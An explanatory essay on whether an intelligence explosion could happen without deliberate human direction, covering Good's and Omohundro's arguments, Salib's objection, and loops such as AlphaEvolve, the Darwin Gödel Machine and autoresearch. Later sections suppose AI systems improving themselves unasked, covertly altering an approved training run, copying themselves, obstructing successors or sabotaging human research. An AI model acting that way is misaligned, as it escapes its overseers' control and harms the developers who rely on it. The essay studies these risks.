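# Whether an intelligence explosion could occur without deliberate human direction, and how its timing could be estimated

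## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next and years of progress happen in months or less. The idea is still a hypothesis. It goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker in the Second World War, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers and futurists. AI companies now discuss it as a real possibility because their systems already write much of the code behind the next generation of systems.

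### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any person.
2. People managed to design that machine. A better designer should manage something better still.
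3. The new machine is in turn a better designer than the old one, and the same reasoning applies to it.
4. Machines therefore keep improving, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in the third step is only implicit in Good's best-known paragraph. But Good clearly had it in mind, since he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones.

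Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the four steps of his argument do not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the series levels off about 21 percent above the first machine.

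The argument also doesn't require people to do anything after they build the first machine. Good called that machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Human control is a condition of that claim, but the four steps of the argument don't depend on it.

### From a self-rewriting program to automated research

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but his argument does not depend on any particular design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, narrowed it to one program. In *Re: AI*, a message to an online mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent,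 uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new hardware through nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats a single seed AI improving extremely fast as the default and most likely future. LessWrong's community reference page *Seed AI* adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention and that the program might start with very little intelligence. It needs only enough to begin improving itself, whereas Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human.

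This picture fits present systems poorly. A modern AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, numbers that a long training process adjusts, rather than in instructions that programmers write. The code that runs the training is small by comparison, and an AI that rewrote it would gain little until a new training run had finished. Ord notes that an AI could change itself more quickly by fine-tuning its own weights or by modifying its harness, the software that surrounds the model and lets it use tools. But developers get better models mostly through research and engineering on a successor.

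Definitions have widened accordingly. Yudkowsky later wrote more generally of "cognitive reinvestment", and an entry on the forum site GreaterWrong counts any case in which a machine gets fast, consistent returns from work on its own cognitive powers, including by seizing other computers. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement is the broadest, covering everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. It applies whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode, merely speed up progress, or fizzle out.

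*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement had not yet happened by that definition, but by Ord's it had arguably been going on since at least 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Ord's sense is more useful for asking how the process might advance without people noticing, because it includes improvement that still involves humans.

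### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Work on it begins with ideas, such as a change to the model's structure or a better mixture of training data. Researchers turn an idea into code and test it, often on small models because full-sized experiments are expensive. According to Anthropic, most progress is incremental. Staff scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

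AI now does much of this part of the work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The test also gave Claude a goal that someone else had chosen. Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and its own researchers in choosing which problems to work on.

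The next step is training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

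An AI can write training data, monitor the training run and repair it. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude took about two hours to trace why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The company would have expected two to three days of work. Extra AI labour cannot make the chips finish a given calculation sooner, so to save computing time it has to find a method that needs less calculation.

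Developers alternate post-training with evaluation until the model meets their specifications, and AI can do some of this work too, by grading answers and reviewing code. They then build the model into a product and decide whether to release it. The feedback does not depend on public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can also deploy a system internally. A model deployed this way can start work on its successor before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

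### Three feedback loops

Better AI can improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, which are processes whose output raises their own input.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and post-training methods, and the resulting better AI does more of the same work. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the cognitive work of hardware research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Each chip then does more, and the added computing power supports more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories, which increases the number of chips.

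| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates on this loop alone | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; less for post-training changes | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

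The last column shows effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so the software loop's 10¹²-fold increase would equal about twelve years of progress at that pace.

The software loop could be the fastest because it has the shortest delays and AI is likely to take it over first. All of the work happens on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff's workflows and generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass on through apprenticeships. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

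The software loop is the fastest, but Forethought gives it the lowest chance of accelerating by itself because it depends on a continuing supply of new ideas, whereas twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. The estimate rises to about 90 percent with all three loops running together, although that explosion might begin no faster than the progress of 2020 to 2024.

The loops also differ in how many people would have to cooperate. A company could run the software loop on chips it already owns. Expanding chip production would require mines, building sites and power supplies in many countries, which probably couldn't happen without many people noticing and agreeing to it. An unexpected explosion would therefore most likely come from the software loop.

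### Help, acceleration and explosion

AI can speed up AI research and still fall well short of causing an intelligence explosion, though reports of such a speedup are often taken to mean that an explosion has started. Suppose a research group working without AI doubles the efficiency of its software once a year.

Suppose AI assistance doubles the group's pace and then helps no further. The first ten doublings take five years, and so do the next ten. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a piece of work. Here it stays at two, so progress is faster than it would be without AI but does not accelerate.

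Now suppose each year's models help a little more, so that the group completes two doublings in the first year, three in the second, four in the third and so on. The first ten doublings take a little over three years and the next ten a little under two. Progress accelerates steadily, and a society could feel the effects strongly but still have time to respond.

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement shortens the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take about 27 months and the next ten take less than three. No real process could follow this pattern indefinitely, but one that followed it only briefly could still matter.

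At the end of the first year, all three versions of the group have completed exactly two doublings, so a single measurement of how much AI helps cannot distinguish them. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower, but either figure measures uplift at only one moment. The three versions differ in how the pace changes afterwards. Forethought likewise argues that handing a loop over to AI gives an initial jump in speed, but that progress may well slow down again unless doubling the research input more than doubles the output.

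Anthropic describes three possible futures along similar lines. The trend may stall. Gains may keep compounding while people set the research directions and judge the results, which the company thought would probably happen. Or AI systems may build their successors by themselves, at a pace that depends on computing power and algorithms and very little on human labour.

### Timelines and takeoffs

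A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and a takeoff is the course and speed of progress after that. Good's argument about machines designing machines concerns takeoff. He also gave a timeline, writing that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth). That forecast was wrong, but his argument about takeoff doesn't depend on it.

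*The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 restatement of Good's argument, describes each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn. The formal version, which GreaterWrong quotes, has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than people; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is far more intelligent still. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing intervenes to prevent it. "Before long" is a claim about the timeline, and both uses of "soon" are claims about takeoff. Somebody can accept either kind of claim and reject the other. One forecaster might expect human-level AI within three years and slow progress from there, while another expects it in forty years with rapid progress afterward. People who discuss takeoff distinguish the two cases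 purely by speed, calling the fast one "hard" and the slow one "soft".

Forecasting when AI will reach a given level requires a view about intelligence explosions only if that level comes after the takeoff starts. The arrival of the first AI that can do a researcher's whole job can be forecast without such a view, although help from earlier systems may bring the date forward. AI far beyond any human could then follow months later in a fast takeoff or decades later in a slow one, so forecasting its arrival requires a view about the takeoff.

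That leaves two questions. The first is whether an intelligence explosion could occur without people deliberately directing it, either because a system starts improving itself or because many separate human decisions add up to an outcome nobody chose. The second is how to estimate when it would happen, given that curve fitting, models of computing power, trends in the tasks AI can do, surveys of experts and direct measurement give different answers. Human involvement affects both. While each round of improvement waits for someone to pick the experiment, pay for the training run or approve the result, those people partly direct the process, and the time they take helps set its pace.

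## What "without deliberate human direction" can mean

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to speed up a training script, goes to bed, and finds a faster script in the morning. The system did all the work, but the researcher chose the task and could have stopped it, so most people would still say a human directed it. A company can hand over a lot of work this way without giving up much direction.

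### Five roles

Directing a research process involves five roles:

- setting the goal, which means deciding what counts as an improvement
- starting the process
- doing the work, from proposing changes to carrying them out
- judging the results and deciding which changes to keep
- allocating chips, money and time, or stopping the process by withdrawing them

People can hold any of these roles without the others, and they can fill a role in advance. A programmer who writes a test and lets software apply it has decided which changes will pass, but may never look at the changes themselves. People can also have the power to stop a process without using it, as the sleeping researcher does for eight hours.

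Doing the work is the weakest form of direction, since someone who only carries out instructions directs very little. It is also the easiest role to measure. Claude's share of the code at Anthropic, for example, is some evidence of who does the work but almost no evidence of who fills the other four roles.

### Four cases

Four cases follow, depending on which roles people give up and whether they mean to.

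1. Unprompted: a system starts improving itself although nobody asked it to. It takes over the starting role, and it has to use computing power that people provided for something else.
2. Accumulated: people automate one step of AI research, then another, until the steps form a loop. Somebody chose each step, but nobody chose the total.
3. Self-sustaining: people start the loop on purpose, and it then continues without them. AI systems do the work and judge the results, and people may lose the ability to stop it.
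4. Directed: people set the goal, decide what counts as success and control the resources throughout, even if AI does all the work.

The unprompted case is undirected on any reading. The accumulated case is undirected too, because "deliberate" has to refer to the explosion and not to each step towards it. For example, a manager can deliberately automate code review without meaning to start an intelligence explosion.

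The self-sustaining case is harder to classify because people direct the start but not what follows, if they can no longer judge the results or stop the process. What they thought they were starting also matters. A company that sets off an explosion while trying to make a cheaper model chose to run the loop without intending an explosion. Speed alone does not make the directed case undirected.

Authors disagree about human direction largely because they have different roles in mind. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines an explosion as a process that, past a certain point, "no longer requires human intervention". This makes the self-sustaining case the standard one, whoever started it, though people may still be able to switch the process off. The paper also quotes a consensus statement from Beijing under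 which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Approval mostly concerns the start, so a company could approve a loop once, comply with the wording, and still be unable to stop it. Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, an AI that develops its successor fully autonomously, depends mainly on who does the work.

Authors also describe different processes. Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, treats recursive improvement as the automation of research and development, which doesn't require a single agent that rewrites itself. The accumulated case fits that picture better than the unprompted one does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise separates the dangers of autonomous systems from those of organisations and competition, such as fragmented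 responsibility and unsafe decisions to deploy. It adds that delegation alone does not end human control, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, people in the accumulated case first build a loop that nobody chose, and only later, if at all, lose the means to undo it.

### Optimization power and crossover

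The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a quantitative way to describe the shift from people to machines in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence I improves is

dI/dt = O / R

where O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, improvement goes twice as fast. Bostrom adds up the effort from the system itself, from the project that builds it and from the rest of the world. The crossover is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system.

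For example, suppose people contribute 10 units of effort a month, the system contributes units equal to a tenth of its intelligence level, and each unit raises that level by one. A system that starts at level 20 contributes 2 units, so at first it improves by 12 levels a month. After about five months it reaches level 100, where it contributes as much as the people do and improves by 20 levels a month. Five months later it improves by about 33 levels a month and contributes 70 percent of the effort.

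With constant recalcitrance, the pace rises by two thirds in the five months before the crossover and by two thirds again in the five months after it, so there is no sudden change at the crossover. The feedback is present from the beginning and becomes the larger part at the crossover. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, which would make the later growth faster, but the book gives no unit of intelligence, so his expectation can't be checked.

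The formula also leaves out most of what direction involves. In the example, people might choose the goal, write the tests and control the power supply for the whole ten months. The process would then still be directed, even though the system would pass the crossover. The formula counts an hour a researcher spends choosing the objective as one hour of effort, although that choice may determine what the system does for the next thousand hours.

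Part of the process can also be undirected when a system is far short of the crossover, for example if it secretly spent 1 percent of a project's total effort on improving itself. People can contribute to the growth in optimization power too. Bostrom expected it to rise once AI reached human level partly because the new abilities would attract interest and lead people to invest more.

### Three systems that improve code

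Several existing systems that run improvement loops with little human labour are a fair test of whether the five roles can be told apart in practice. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one in which language models search for better computer programs. A user supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator runs and scores the resulting programs, and the best ones go into a database that is used to build the next round of prompts.

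AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this closes a feedback loop, but a very weak one, since 1 percent of a three-month training run is about a day. Google DeepMind also reports that optimising such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which could matter more for the pace of research.

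People still had to set the goal, and doing so took a lot of work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to code for computing on encrypted data, a programmer configures the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator before anything runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they asked for before AlphaEvolve reliably moved towards valid solutions.

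The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-improvement in the ordinary sense. Its name refers to a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead. They began with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round:

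1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding benchmark, and enters the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Some of the gain was specific to the tasks that guided the search, since the best agent had scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection. But much of it carried over, since the agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, which it had not been tested on during the search.

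Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so better coding never led to better modifications. That version's gains tapered off quickly. This is decent evidence that the feedback helped, although each run changed only the tools and working methods around a frozen language model.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a simpler loop called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It gives an AI agent a small language model to train on a single chip. The agent edits one file of training code, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise, running about twelve experiments an hour. A second file, which the agent may not edit, contains the data preparation and scoring. A human writes the third file,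 which contains the instructions.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) gives the same result as a fall from 2.02 to 1.80 hours in the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different and much less sophisticated model. The experiments improved that small model but did not change the agent's own underlying model.

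| Role | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Karpathy's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Users, through the problem statement and evaluator | Researchers choose the benchmarks; agents choose each feature | Karpathy, through the instructions and the score |
| Starting the process | A programmer | The researchers | Whoever gives the agent its first prompt |
| Doing the work | Gemini models | The agents, using a frozen language model | A coding agent such as Claude or Codex |
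| Judging the results | The evaluator; Google decides what to deploy | The benchmarks, with researchers monitoring | A fixed scoring program |
| Allocating resources or stopping | Google and its users | Researchers, through fixed selection rules, time limits and an isolated environment | The person who owns the chip |

All three belong to the directed case. People set the overall goal, started the process and could stop it. They had also fixed the tests in advance, which is why the loops could run so quickly. Karpathy's agent would not get through twelve experiments an hour if a person had to judge each one.

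Karpathy's loop looks the least supervised, but a person had instructed its agent to keep working through the night. In a post reproduced on the blog Garry's List, Karpathy described the aim as research progress "without any of your own involvement". Under the instruction file, which the coding-tool maker Verdent quotes, the agent must not ask whether to continue. It must assume that the human may be asleep and keep working until somebody stops it.

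The work does not require an agent that can reason about research. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared agents that edit training code with older search algorithms that choose settings by mathematical rules. The agents were competitive, but even with models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 they did not beat the best of the older algorithms, which nobody would describe as directing anything. Karpathy answered a similar comparison by saying that an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. That is true, and it lets an agent do a wider range of work, but it doesn't give the agent any of the other roles.

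To become self-sustaining, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have to retrain its underlying language model and change the rules that select parents, neither of which it could do. Zhang and colleagues mention both as future work. The system would also need a supply of chips that people could not easily withdraw. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of such a system unmodifiable, so that this part could evaluate and halt the rest.

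### What improves, and whose self it is

The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) classifies such systems along two axes. One is what improves, which may be a single output, the language model, the harness around it, the environment in which it learns, or the "Improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The survey reserves the term recursive self-improvement for loops that change the Improver and then use the changed version. It lists AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's loop as improving outputs only, and the Darwin Gödel Machine as improving its harness and Improver. This is right for Karpathy's loop but a little narrow for AlphaEvolve, whose output went into training Gemini, although that happened through a decision at Google and not within AlphaEvolve itself.

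The other axis, "who drives", is the source of feedback, which may be people, the environment (as when software passes or fails a test), another AI, or criteria that themselves evolve. Despite its name, this axis covers little more than who or what judges results. Liu and colleagues state that an AI grader does not count as human-steered just because people wrote its marking scheme. A loop can therefore have no human driver on their chart even if people set its goal, started it and can switch it off.

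Evolving criteria are more serious. In the three loops above, people expressed the goal through a fixed test, so a system that rewrites the test also changes the goal. Even a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as people intended. The survey describes an experiment in which self-modifying agents picked up unsafe instructions from a tampered benchmark and kept them after the researchers switched to a clean one.

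To sustain itself, a loop would need an Improver that keeps finding gains once people are no longer involved, and the survey includes some evidence on this. One project it covers, MetaRSI-v1, compared an updated Improver with the original from the same starting system. The updated Improver gained 7.2 points in the next round, compared with 4.9 for the original, and 26.2 points over five rounds, compared with 20.7. However, the gains shrank over the rounds with both Improvers. A similar comparison in another project, AIDE², ended at 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show any difference.

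Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that what counts as the "self" depends on where the boundary around a system is drawn. If the boundary includes only the language model, none of the three loops directly changed the self. If it also includes the model's harness, the Darwin Gödel Machine did. If it includes all of Google, engineers among them, AlphaEvolve helped a company improve itself, as companies have always done. Asking who holds each role avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't require finding a single self, which the accumulated case may not have.

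Salvaggio also quotes a technical paper as saying that every improvement loop assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and doubts that present signals are good enough. On this view, a closed loop converges on the same few ideas. The evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished conference submissions and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents managed much of the work, including setting up experiments, but they judged it badly and did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. This is evidence against a self-sustaining loop built from those particular models. It is much weaker evidence against the accumulated case, where people can keep judging results for years while they automate everything else.

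## Could an AI system begin improving itself on its own initiative?

An AI system might start improving itself without being asked, as a step toward whatever it was already trying to do, because greater ability would help it succeed. This is the usual argument for the possibility, and its best-known version comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to self-improvement, and the case for it runs as follows:

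1. The system pursues a goal, meaning that it takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Greater ability would help it achieve almost any goal.
3. The system can predict the effects of its actions well enough to recognise this.
4. It can change its own software or hardware, or find another way to get the same benefit.
5. It will therefore try to improve itself.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A more efficient algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so an early improvement is worth a lot. Locking the robot out of its own code might not stop it from improving itself, because it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. Giving it an aversion to editing its code might not work either, since it could build a second program to do the calculation. Omohundro thought that trying to stop such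 systems from improving themselves was hopeless, and that designers should instead make sure the improved systems behave well.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends a more cautious version. It lists "cognitive enhancement" as an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving other goals, and Bostrom expects many kinds of intelligent agent to pursue it. But he notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and that extra intelligence is sometimes not worth the time, effort or storage it requires. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects an agent to value enhancement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

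### Do the premises hold?

Critics most often attack the premise that the system pursues a goal. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay reproduced in a Google Groups post, describes present systems as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. Training selected them for doing tasks well, not for surviving on their own. Boudry similarly argues in *What Does AI Want?* that whether a deployed language model deceives anyone has no effect on how widely it spreads, whereas what a gene does affects how common it becomes.

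These are good reasons to doubt that today's systems have a lasting desire to improve themselves. However, Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because an assigned task also gives a system a goal for as long as the task lasts.

Whether self-improvement is worthwhile then depends heavily on how long the task lasts. Suppose an agent could spend 10 hours making itself 25 percent faster. Including those 10 hours, it would finish a 40-hour task in 42 hours and a 100-hour task in 90. It would save time only on tasks longer than 50 hours. So greater ability may be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth acquiring for most tasks, particularly if acquiring it takes months. Omohundro's chess robot avoids this problem because it has unlimited games left to play.

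Recognising the benefit of self-improvement is probably the easiest premise to satisfy. The argument is short and has been public for years, and language models learn from public text. But a model that can explain the argument when asked may never apply it to its own situation while fixing a bug. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives this possibility little attention when it concludes that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will".

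### Salib's objection

Omohundro noted that a change could subtly alter the system's goals. The system would then spend its whole future working towards something else, which would be a disaster by the standard of its present goals, so it would study itself carefully before changing anything. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) turns this risk into an objection to the whole argument. People have reason to be wary of building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make it share their goals. An AI considering an improved successor has the same problem, so if it understands this, it has reason to hold back. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" their successors, but the argument requires only that they act as if they did.

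Salib begins with a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It builds a more capable AI to collect steel, which then starts dismantling the hardware the first AI runs on.

Giving the successor the same goal does not always solve this problem. If the original is rewarded only for paperclips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that reward is rewarded only for its own paperclips, so the two compete. The original could avoid this by having both systems share a single reward, or by retraining itself instead of building a new system.

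Even then the goals could differ, because a system in training may learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward, a problem called goal misgeneralization. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment where there were always more chests than keys. It learned to collect every key. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

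The paperclip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same reward might learn to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would consider it a failure. The original could not simply copy its learned goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of parameters, and finding it is one of the main unsolved problems for human researchers too.

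Salib argues that whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. If alignment came first, nothing would restrain the system. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument about danger, only a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs have any influence over it.

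The objection is a good one, but the reason to hold back can be weak or strong. Suppose a system expects to achieve one unit of its goal if it stays as it is. An improved version that keeps the goal achieves V units, and one that loses the goal achieves nothing. If the goal survives with probability p, improvement is worth pV, so the gamble pays when

p > 1 / V

If self-improvement would only double what a system achieves, it is worthwhile only if the system's goal is more likely than not to survive. If the system would achieve a thousand times as much, a chance slightly better than one in a thousand is enough. The threshold is higher if the successor would work against the original goal, as in Omohundro's example of a book-loving agent that someone alters into a book burner. But in Bostrom's special case, where the system has unbounded goals and could gain a decisive lead, the potential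 gain V is enormous, so Salib's objection is weakest in the most dangerous case.

The threshold also falls if staying the same is risky. A system with a 10 percent chance of remaining in use expects a tenth of a unit from doing nothing, so a doubling becomes worthwhile once the goal's chance of surviving exceeds 5 percent. Salib observes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct the development of new ones. It is at least as good a reason for an AI to risk improving itself.

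### Replies to the objection

Some improvements seem to leave an AI's goals unchanged. A model that runs on faster chips, or on more of them, keeps the same weights. Salib accepts that this is relatively low-risk but considers it limited. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. Speed could also change priorities, since a human mind running thousands of times faster would find the ordinary world very slow. The factory argument is weak, because an AI could get a large speedup from existing chips. Salib is right that the gain is limited, though, because once the system has all the chips it can reach, it needs better software or more hardware to go further.

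A system could also copy itself, since an exact copy has the same weights. Salib argues that a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" refers to whoever holds it, so each copy becomes a rival. He also notes that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. A system could reduce both risks by making copies only for a particular job and deleting them afterwards. It could also test a modified copy in isolation and discard it if the results looked wrong. The original would need to stay in control during the test, because a copy whose goals had changed would have no reason to restore the old ones.

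A simple goal may be easier to pass on than a complicated one. If so, Salib's objection would restrain an AI that only wants paperclips less than one with something like human values, which is the opposite of what safety requires. Salib replies that a programmer can write "make paperclips" in one line, but the goal a system learns is probably much messier. This holds as long as AI is produced by training methods like today's. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI might instead design a far more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. Later improvements would then be safer for that new system, although the original AI would still have to get its own goals into the new design once.

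A system may also misjudge the danger or never consider it. Salib thinks this unlikely, because a system that intentionally improves itself must understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently. That understanding is most of what it needs to see the danger. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this view poorly, because its agents rewrote their own code based on benchmark scores, and no step in the procedure checked whether their goals had shifted. Salib excludes such tool-like systems from "self-improvement", though he calls them a serious danger. This is a fair answer to Omohundro, who was discussing agents with goals, but an intelligence explosion could start from either kind of system. A system that sees the danger may also go ahead anyway, as human AI developers have done.

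Finally, developers may make the improvement themselves, whatever the AI would prefer. In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), an interview about the paper, Salib said that the leading companies were deliberately building models to help with frontier AI research. In the most speculative part of its argument, the paper suggests that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might cooperate to prevent this, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research. By 2026, models that could explain the alignment problem were writing most of the code at Anthropic, and progress had not levelled off. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which applied only if AIs had a say. But it does mean that an AI's reluctance, even if real, gives little protection against an explosion that people are helping to cause.

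### What a present system would need

Omohundro's remaining premise is that the system can act. To improve itself, it would need computing power, time, access to the parts it would change, and a way to tell whether a change helped. How much of each it needs depends on what it tries to improve.

| | Changing its harness | Fine-tuning its own weights | Training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Files that contain its tools and instructions | Its weights and some training code | Training code and data |
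| Computing power | Little more than it already uses | A few chips or many, depending on the model | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for a frontier model |
| Measure of improvement | Scores on the relevant tasks | The same scores, plus checks that other abilities survive | Small experiments that predict how the full-sized model will turn out |
| Time | Minutes to days | Hours to weeks | Months |

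A model that answers questions on a public website normally has none of this access. A coding agent inside an AI company may have much of it, because its ordinary work includes editing training code and running experiments. It still couldn't easily take over tens of thousands of chips for months without anyone noticing. It would be easier to alter a training run that people had already approved and paid for, because the agent would then have to hide only its own change.

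An AI system may struggle to tell whether it has improved. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments in which models revised their own answers. The gains stopped after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often got worse. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. But any system needs some way to check whether a change helped, and a system working in secret has fewer checks available. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* adds that intelligence is not a single quantity that a system can simply increase, but argues that many small optimisations could still add up to a mild form of superintelligence, even if none of them makes the next one easier.

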